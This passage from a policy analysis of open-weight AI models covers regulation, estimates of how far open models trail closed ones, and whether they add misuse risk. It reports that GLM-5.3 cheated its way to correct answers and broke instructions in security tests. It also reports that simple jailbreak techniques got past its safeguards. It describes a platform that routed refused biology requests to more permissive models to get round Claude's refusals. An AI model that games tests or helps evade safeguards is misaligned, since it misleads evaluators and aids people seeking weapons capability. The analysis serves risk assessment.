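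That is a reasonable standard, but the essay's judgement of the evidence is dated. It claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox make that hard to defend for computer security. The claim may hold up better for biology, where experiments take longer and the evidence is thinner.

### Amodei's answer to the letter

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a position against advocates of open models, but OpenAI soon signed the letter. Critics such as Sacks suspect that the closed developers want rules that would keep out competitors.

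On 27 July Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He agreed that open-weight models widen access and strengthen competition. He thought they could be riskier than closed models, but said that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not reduce that risk, since criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

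He proposed instead that the US stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He supports chip controls mainly because of a different fear, that an authoritarian government will overtake the US and use AI for military domination or repression. A model trained in secret for an army would worry him more than one that anyone can download.

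He disagrees with the signatories most sharply about biology. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if all went well. If he is right, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders. But he says testing should settle whether this worry is correct and whether open models add risk.

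The two sides are closer on testing than the public argument suggests. The AI Frontiers essay would accept mandatory evaluations by outsiders before release, with the results shared with government institutes. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary commitments to pre-release tests a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time. It is harder to settle what should happen when an open model fails. The AI Frontiers essay would have the developer document a considered decision, while Amodei's post doesn't explain what should follow. If developers couldn't publish a model that failed, the test would effectively ban the release of those weights.

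### What a US or European rule could reach

American and European regulators can't directly control what Chinese developers publish, so a national ban lengthens the lag only until the first release it doesn't cover. If an American developer could publish a model with a certain ability in month 5 and a Chinese developer could do so in month 7, an American ban would lengthen the lag by two months. If the Chinese developer were ready first, the ban wouldn't lengthen the lag at all, but it would still keep the American model off the market.

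A government could also put pressure on the sites that distribute models. The US could order Hugging Face or GitHub to remove certain weights, but the weights might still be available on ModelScope, a Chinese site. Tse and colleagues want such platforms to identify their customers and monitor use, but they note that the conditions attached to a model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Licences don't work much better. Özcan and colleagues report that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

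American policy has concentrated on how Chinese developers build their models. The Trump administration treats large-scale distillation of American models as "adversarial", and in July 2026 it was threatening sanctions against Chinese laboratories, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that the US let approved Chinese buyers purchase Nvidia's H200 chips at a 25 per cent surcharge but blocked the newer Blackwell chips. Such measures could slow the arrival of open models without any rule on openness, but they would also slow models that China never publishes.

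Özcan and colleagues found that in mid-2025 the US had no enforceable rules specific to open-weight models. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed licensing schemes that would allow only low-risk frontier models to be open, and several states have tried to make developers liable for what others do with their models. The AI Frontiers essay argues that such liability falls hardest on open developers, because they can't control how their models are later used.

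The EU has gone further with a code of practice that covers both open and closed models, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of the most capable models are expected to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect their systems, even if they publish the weights. Anyone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or risks becomes its provider under the rules. That gives a European company that adapts a Chinese model a reason to be careful, but a criminal group that removes a model's safeguards is unlikely to comply.

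Chinese rules are the most likely to reach the releases that matter most. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. A later framework from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on prohibited uses and warn users about risks. Neither appears to require a developer to keep a dangerous model private. The restraint so far has come from companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which could reverse their decisions.

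An international agreement would therefore need China. Amodei says that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China is also at risk from them. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that cooperation is possible, since the US worked with both the Soviet Union and China to control nuclear, biological and chemical arms. The diplomatic starting point was weak, because the declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 endorsed open-source AI without separating advanced models from the rest, and the US and UK didn't sign it.

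A ban on publishing certain weights would be easier to monitor than a ban on secret weapons programmes, because other countries would notice a public release at once. They couldn't reverse it, though, so the agreement would have to deter developers beforehand, and its strength would depend on each government's willingness to punish its own companies.

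## How far open models trail in research ability

All sides of this dispute rely on an estimate of the lag, because a restriction works for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from three to ten months. None measures research ability directly, and much of the spread comes from differences in how people define catching up and which tests they use.

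### How to compute a lag

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored 151.6. The first closed model to pass that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore trailed by 153 days, or about five months.

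The scores are less exact than they look. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro score less than two points apart, but Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, though, because some of the uncertainty affects both scores in the same way. If a benchmark is easier than Epoch AI estimates, for example, both scores are too high.

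Epoch AI deals with this by resampling. It draws a new set of results at random from the ones it has, recalculates every model's score, and repeats this many times. If the open model scores higher than the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the repetitions, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

This rule is generous to open models. Suppose that under it Kimi K2.6 counts as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but not with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3 and came out on 5 February 2026. Kimi's lag would then be 74 days, about half the lag calculated from the scores alone. Epoch AI puts the average lag for January to May 2026 at four months under this rule and six months if the open model must score higher.

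The average also matters because a lag calculated on the day of an open release shows open models at their best. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, scored 148.2. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, so by plain scores Kimi K2.5 was nearly six months behind when it was new and more than eight months behind by 19 April, the day before its successor appeared.

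### Months, points and direction

Epoch AI also reports the gap in points, which averaged 8 over the same period (90 per cent interval 7 to 11). That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The gap in points measures how much better the best closed model is on a given day, whereas the lag measures how long ago closed models were at the open models' level.

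If closed developers speed up while open models stay six months behind, the gap in points grows, because closed models gain more ability each month. The gap in points matters more for competition at the frontier, but the lag in months matters more for a danger that arises at a fixed level of ability.

Researchers can also measure lag backward or forward. The backward lag is the age of the closed models that today's best open model has matched. The forward lag is how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one. Toner's buffer and the earlier formula for harm avoided need the forward lag, but researchers can compute it only after the matching open model arrives.

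GPT-5 shows how much the measured lag depends on the method. Closed models reached its score of 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 became the first open model clearly above it on 20 April 2026, so GPT-5's lead over open models lasted more than eight months. By the backward-looking method, however, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind, because no closed model passed its slightly higher score until November. When Epoch AI's study ended on 28 May, no open model had matched Gemini 3 Pro's score after more than six months.

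### The published estimates

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that model comparable in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

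In AISI's July 2026 study, GLM-5.2 attempted 70 short cyber tasks five times each and performed about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes a human expert around 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so its estimate of the lag had shrunk.

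Two later estimates use other scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber ability, where GLM-5.3 was the best open model in October 2026. In the newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted how many days earlier closed models had reached the open models' level. He put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

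Another method sets a mark at every five percentage points on each benchmark and counts the months from when a closed model first passes each mark to when an open model does. DeepSeek's R1, for example, passed several marks in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed the previous September, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026, this method gives a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

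| Estimate | Tasks | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks in one index | Average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, two of them not public | Ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American trend | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks in one index | Daily average since January 2026 | 4 months (6 by plain scores) |
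| Fixed scores on 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Nine public and eight private benchmarks | Time between the first closed and first open model at each score | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Science, software, mathematics and cyber | Closest older American model to GLM-5.2 | 6 months overall, 4 cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | Closest older closed model to GLM-5.2 | 4 months short, almost 7 long |
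| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Photos of half-built furniture | Comparison of open and closed scores | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Many cyber benchmarks in one index | Closed frontier at the score of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall scores | Days since closed models were at the same level | 93 days (Kimi), 177 (Ergo) |

The table doesn't show a clear trend over time because its rows use different tasks and rules. Only estimates made by the same group with the same method can show a trend. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber ability shrank between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four.

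### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can train on a public benchmark, deliberately or because its questions have spread across the internet, and a model's score then rises faster than its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as closed models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones that made the model look bad.

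CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and by 36 points on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Leaked questions may not explain the whole difference between the two gaps, since PortBench is also harder and the tests measure different parts of programming.

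Private benchmarks have a problem too, because closed developers have had some access to a few of the eight, which could have raised their scores and made the lag look longer. The difference between public and private benchmarks is still large enough to take seriously. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the lag may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

Easy tests hide gaps in a different way. CAISI gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the chance that the model solves the task as

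p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On an ability scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times higher. The resulting gap in success rates is smaller on easy tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro should succeed about 7 per cent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and about 88 per cent of the time on one that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time.

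Open models can appear to catch up on a fixed set of benchmarks only because models have improved so much that the benchmarks no longer distinguish the good ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure every past model with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

Jamie Dborin, who founded a company that serves AI models, showed in June 2026 that a single measure of the lag can mislead. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), he drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and the line reached zero on 3 December. But when he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December,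 Raschka estimated that the best open model was still three months behind.

Testers can also make an open model look worse by running it badly. Hosting companies sometimes introduce faults or compress the weights too far, and a tester who wants to keep questions private may use one of them instead of the developer's own service. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published scores. Even then, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt format that Z.ai supplied. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them.

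Estimates of the lag can be too long or too short when some models go untested. If nobody tested the first open model that could have passed a given score, the estimate uses an open model released months later and overstates the lag. Missing the first closed model to pass that score has the opposite effect. Epoch AI leaves out models with too few public results, and it notes that closed developers don't always release their best models.

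### Conflicting reports in late 2026

In early November, PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that the gap had narrowed again. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months, up from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six.

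The nine-month figure is a forecast about Chinese models. It assumes that the US will make it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries and closed developers will get better at blocking distillation. Z.ai has reportedly already delayed releases because it has fewer chips, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, which could reduce the effect.

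Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index in November, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. That is a wide gap for a model that Raschka put only three months behind. Some of the difference may come from the tests, because Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index so that developers couldn't train on most of it, and Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added benchmarks. Timing also explains some of it, because Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November immediately widened the gap in points without changing how long ago closed models had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro.

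### From test scores to research ability

Most of these tests measure something other than general research ability. In CAISI's tests on GPQA Diamond, which consists of expert-level multiple-choice science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, Claude Mythos Preview 92.9 and GPT-5.5 95.5. On FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and GPT-5.5 79.0, with an uncertainty of about three points on each score, so the test can't reliably separate them. Mythos Preview was further ahead, at 83.0.

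These results suggest a very short lag in science, but they are weak evidence about research. OpenAI's FrontierScience has two parts, one of olympiad problems with short answers and one of open-ended problems like those a researcher with a doctorate would face. CAISI ran only the olympiad part. GPQA scores are already near the maximum, so they would hide even a large difference in ability.

Open models seem to lag further behind on long tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and almost seven on the simulated network attack, which requires a model to follow a plan over many steps. AISI treats the longer task as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it loses track of the plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) thinks this fits a wider pattern in which open models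 look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's PortBench results suggest the same.

METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The most recent Chinese open-weight model with a METR result appears to be Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its result was about 58 minutes, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, so it was more than eight months behind. That result is over a year old, METR has since changed its method, and the tasks are mostly about software.

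Epoch AI's furniture test covers physical objects, which most benchmarks leave out. Models must reason about 60 photos from three furniture builds, which is a little like helping a scientist who shares a photo of faulty equipment. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. But assembling furniture is very different from lab work such as growing cells.

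None of the estimates above covers laboratory troubleshooting or paper replication, in which a model tries to reproduce a published result from the paper alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. But its main chart tracks the best model to date, and its estimate that open models lag by four to eight months comes from outside data on general ability. The lag in the skill that matters most to this dispute is therefore unknown.

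As a rough judgement, open models more plausibly trail by six to nine months than by three or four in the ability to run a research project. Research projects are long and their problems are new, with no published answers, so they resemble the long, private tests more than the short, public ones. But a weapon maker may not need a model that can run a project. Someone who does the laboratory work and asks the model why an experiment failed is giving it short tasks, and the lag for those may be much smaller. If so, open models will help people with their experiments well before the models can do research on their own.

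### The effect of restrictions on the lag

Limits on distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak on cyber ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If Moonshot did train on Fable's answers, those answers would have included few on advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests.

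The accusation is unproven, and GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the explanation. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber ability than overall, even though its developer had faced similar filters. A real test would compare the lag in restricted and unrestricted fields across many models, and nobody has done that.

### Whether any open model has matched Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful test of how long open models will take to catch up, because Anthropic released it to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 and AISI considered it one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. AISI's July figure of four to seven months is how long open models took to match earlier models. AISI said it couldn't predict whether open models would match this jump.

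The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test in July, just before Moonshot released the model's weights. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 finished an average of 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

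The difference was larger when the models had to write attacks on the Chrome browser's code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on this test, ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57 per cent for Mythos Preview earlier that month. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in the first run and 24 in the second, so the two runs may not be exactly comparable, but that difference is small beside the 25-point gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20.

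Kimi K3 didn't match Mythos Preview, but an open model that can sometimes take over a weakly defended network is already dangerous. The institutes ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how Kimi K3 would do against a well-defended company.

It is unclear whether later open models have matched Mythos Preview. If Barry's estimate of six to seven months is counted back from 16 October, it gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, and Mythos Preview came out in the middle of that period. GLM-5.3 may have reached its level or fallen just short. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to have matched it, because Moonshot deliberately weakened that model's hacking ability. No AISI result published by early December, almost eight months after Mythos Preview's release, appears to show an open model matching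 it. Either the lag for this jump is longer than AISI's earlier range, or an open model has caught up and nobody has published the test.

### Unreleased models and the cost of running open ones

Published estimates of how far open models trail count from a closed model's release, but developers often have the model earlier. If a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in October, the published lag is six months and the full lag is nine. The full lag is the better estimate of how far ahead the best developers are. But a restriction can only deny people a model they would otherwise have had, so its benefit starts in April, because the company was already holding the model back until then.

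Closed models' scores can also overstate what the public can use. CAISI and AISI switched off the outer filters on American models for their joint tests. That is the right way to measure ability, but an ordinary customer can't get the same performance from a restricted model. In a field where closed models refuse most requests, an open model that trails by seven months on the tests may already be the most helpful one available to the public.

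Amateurs who want to run an open model on their own computers, however, face a longer lag than these estimates suggest, because open models can be expensive to run. Park (2026) reports in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, or the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips.

Cost is almost no barrier for someone willing to use a hosting company. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A lower price can make up for some of the difference in ability, because a person can afford many more attempts. A model that succeeds in one of ten tries is far less reliable than one that succeeds in seven, but an attacker who can retry without being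 caught may need only one success.

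## Whether an open model with equal scores adds equal risk

An open-weight model that matches a restricted closed model on every test may not be equally dangerous. Test scores measure only what a model can do when it complies. The harm also depends on how often the model refuses, who can run it, whether malicious people choose it and whether anyone notices them. People on both sides still tend to treat two such models as equally dangerous. Critics of restriction do this when they argue that the closed model's limits no longer protect anyone, as do open developers when they argue that their release adds no risk.

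*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways of testing a model for misuse. Evaluators can give it questions or multi-step tasks and mark the results automatically, ask experts to probe it for dangerous help, or run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. The estimates of how far open models trail closed ones come from automated tests. One well-known example has 322 questions about practical virology lab work, written by virologists with doctorates. Two models with the same score on it probably give advice of similar quality, but the score doesn't show whether a person could act on that advice. Only uplift trials measure that, and few exist.

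Models with equal scores can also differ in ability. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and tested it on short technical problems, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended searches for flaws in real products. The model did best on the short problems. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests, but also broke instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. A score that counts those answers overstates the model's skill, because real targets rarely offer the shortcuts that a test does.

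### What the models refuse

In 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested models for refusals as well as ability. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark with it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

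An open developer therefore couldn't count Opus 4.7's cyber ability as help that people already had. But the finding also supports the objection to restrictions. Anyone who can run GLM-5.2 has a compliant assistant a few months behind the frontier, so a closed model's refusals deny that person only the last few months of progress.

CAISI found the same pattern in biology, where GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than the American models in the comparison. Users who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so a refusal rate is mainly useful for judging the risk from casual users and customers of a hosted service.

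Anthropic researchers tested the next model in the series, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber abilities available to malicious users, though they accept that defenders benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so the comparison needs an independent check. The paper also overstates how much the safeguards matter. Stronger ones would have stopped some casual misuse, but a capable group could have removed them once Z.ai published the weights.

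### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had to judge the danger of an open release before it published the gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that attackers would modify the model, so they trained their own versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They kept those versions private and tested them against other models.

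The modified versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level in both fields. gpt-oss may have slightly raised the biological ability available to the public from open-weight models, but not substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after training with OpenAI's own advanced methods. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

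The "High" level is a fixed standard, but the comparison with other open models uses a post-AI baseline, which can rise each time a rival publishes something more dangerous. Gpt-oss was acceptable on both measures, so OpenAI never had to decide what to do with a model that reached High but was no more capable than its open rivals.

The study was a demanding test for its time, because few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI can. It couldn't account for techniques that people discovered later, and it measured the model's performance rather than what a person could do with its help. The fact that gpt-oss trailed o3 is also no longer a reason to presume an open-weight model harmless, because Kimi K2.6 has since passed GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model than o3, on Epoch AI's index.

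The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, November 2026) rates its open model's risk in offensive cyber work as "Limited". It argues that Beam's abilities are in line with those of comparable open-weight models and include nothing decisive or new that would favour attackers. Reflection says Beam outperforms every Western open model but falls short of the leading open models in cyber offence.

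If attackers can already download a stronger model, Beam probably adds little to what they can do. Criminals have no obvious reason to avoid Chinese models, while some companies and governments do, so a strong Western model may help honest users more than malicious ones. But this argument covers only cyber ability, and it depends on the stronger models being as easy to obtain and run as Beam.

Reflection also tests how well Beam follows its safety policies, using conversations in 15 categories that range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Conversations in the middle of that range show whether a model refuses legitimate work that looks suspicious. The results can't predict what the model will do after someone removes its refusals.

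### Who can run the model

Hardware limits how many people can run an open model without a hosting company. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Holding it in memory takes about 11 Nvidia H200 chips, which is far beyond a home computer but within reach of a university or a modest company.

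The hardware barrier can fall quickly. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released two months later, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at the same precision, it would fit on about five of the same chips, although it is better at cyber tasks than the earlier model. The staged release delayed the weights by only two weeks.

Whether an open model adds as much risk as a closed one with equal scores depends partly on how many people can run it. Suppose 100 groups want help with a dangerous task. Ninety would try a well-known closed service, but its safeguards turn away nine in ten, so nine groups get help. Only 30 groups can run the open model, but it refuses none of them, so 30 get help. Without safeguards, the closed model would help all 90.

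In this invented case, the open model helps 30 groups, the restricted closed model helps nine, and the unrestricted closed model helps 90. The open model would be safer than the restricted one only if fewer than nine groups could run it. Equal scores are not enough to decide whether to publish an open model or lift a restriction on a closed one. The open developer should compare its model's 30 groups with the restricted model's nine, and the closed developer should compare its unrestricted model's 90 with the open model's 30.

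### Turning advice into laboratory work

These comparisons assume that a model's answers help people do dangerous things, which is far from certain in biology. In a randomised laboratory trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a sequence of biological tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and others had only the internet. Roughly four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, against five without it (6.6 per cent).

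Too few people finished the whole sequence for the trial to show much about it. Even if ten people had finished with AI instead of four, the difference from the five in the other group would not have been statistically significant. The results for individual tasks are more informative. Hong and colleagues estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence leans towards a modest benefit, but it is also compatible with AI making no difference, lowering a novice's chance of success, or more than doubling it.

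Small gains on each task could add up over a project. If a procedure had three independent steps and AI made success at each 1.4 times as likely, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. Using the ends of the interval instead of 1.4 gives a range from less than half the original chance to more than ten times it. The trial hasn't shown such compounding, and the number of people who finished is no evidence of it.

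Other uplift trials have found much larger effects on the accuracy of people's answers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites one in which a group was about four times as accurate as its controls. But a novice with the right answer may still contaminate a culture. The gap between the two results suggests that a lack of manual skill and practice holds novices back more than a lack of information does. That limit would apply equally to users of closed and open models.

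The trial counts against the strongest claims about novices, including that a model with a high score on virology questions can guide an untrained person through a dangerous procedure. It doesn't show how much trained scientists could gain, since they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. A model's general research ability should also matter most to trained scientists.

Hong's trial also can't show what the best models of late 2026 would do, and it found no plateau that would justify extrapolating from its result. A model that can interpret a photo of a failed experiment, or plan the next one, might help with the steps that stopped Hong's novices. Until someone repeats the trial with newer models, the benefit could be large or negligible.

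The trial may be more informative about open models than about closed ones. Open-weight models had reached the general scores of mid-2025 closed models by the spring of 2026, so the trial is the best available guide to how much those open models would help a beginner. That inference assumes that models with equal scores give equal help, which no laboratory trial has tested directly.

### Whether people switch when a model refuses

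Malicious users matter more than average ones, and evidence about them is scarce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, which protects the scientists but prevents others from checking its judgement.

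Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, summarises all five.

| Research | What Claude's safeguards did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter chikungunya virus, at a military institute | Blocked the requests | The platform sent refused requests to other models |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on weaker models | Claude helped with study design and analysis; Anthropic judged the uplift limited |
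| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses evade immunity | Did not block it, because the stated aim was benign | Opus 5 prepared the whole application in about an hour |
| Design of venom-based compounds | No block reported | Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional limits |
| Redesign of toxins | No block reported | Anthropic banned the account |

The chikungunya case is the best evidence on switching between models. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers knew Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The developers then routed biology requests to more permissive models automatically, and tested the system to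 make sure Claude never received requests it would refuse.

Williams and colleagues questioned whether attackers could easily switch between models. In this case, one group of developers made the switch for dozens of scientists, who didn't need to know about it. Anthropic doesn't say that the permissive models were open-weight, so the case shows that people get around refusals, but not that they choose open models to do it. An open model would suit this purpose well, since no company could cut off the platform's access to it.

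The platform's developers kept using Claude, which continued to give editorial help with write-ups of the chikungunya research. Williams and colleagues had warned that two models together may do more than either alone.

In other cases in the disclosure, people divided work between Claude and models they ran themselves. A consultant who appeared to work with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform used models on local machines, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped further design work but left the platform running. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write targeting software and connected it to a self-hosted model. Neither project was biological, but both used the closed model for the hard engineering and a local one where they needed independence.

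Criminals also kept using Claude while capable open models were available. Several people whom Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used it during break-ins. In one case, an attacker spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. A stolen key lets an attacker use a closed model for free, without having to set it up, and the provider records the use under the victim's account.

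The disclosure covers only people whom Anthropic caught using its own models. It would miss anyone who had moved entirely to an open model, so no number of cases could show what share of malicious users switch. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos apart from one case of distillation. That fits its claim that the stronger safeguards work, but the report covers activity only up to August 2026 and Fable had been public since June, so misuse had little time to appear.

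### What monitoring adds

A developer that hosts its own model can do more to prevent misuse than have the model refuse requests. In a risk report, Anthropic lists protections for its models that include real-time filters, later review of conversations, access controls, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, investigation of suspicious groups and rapid response. Most of these work only when users reach the model through a company.

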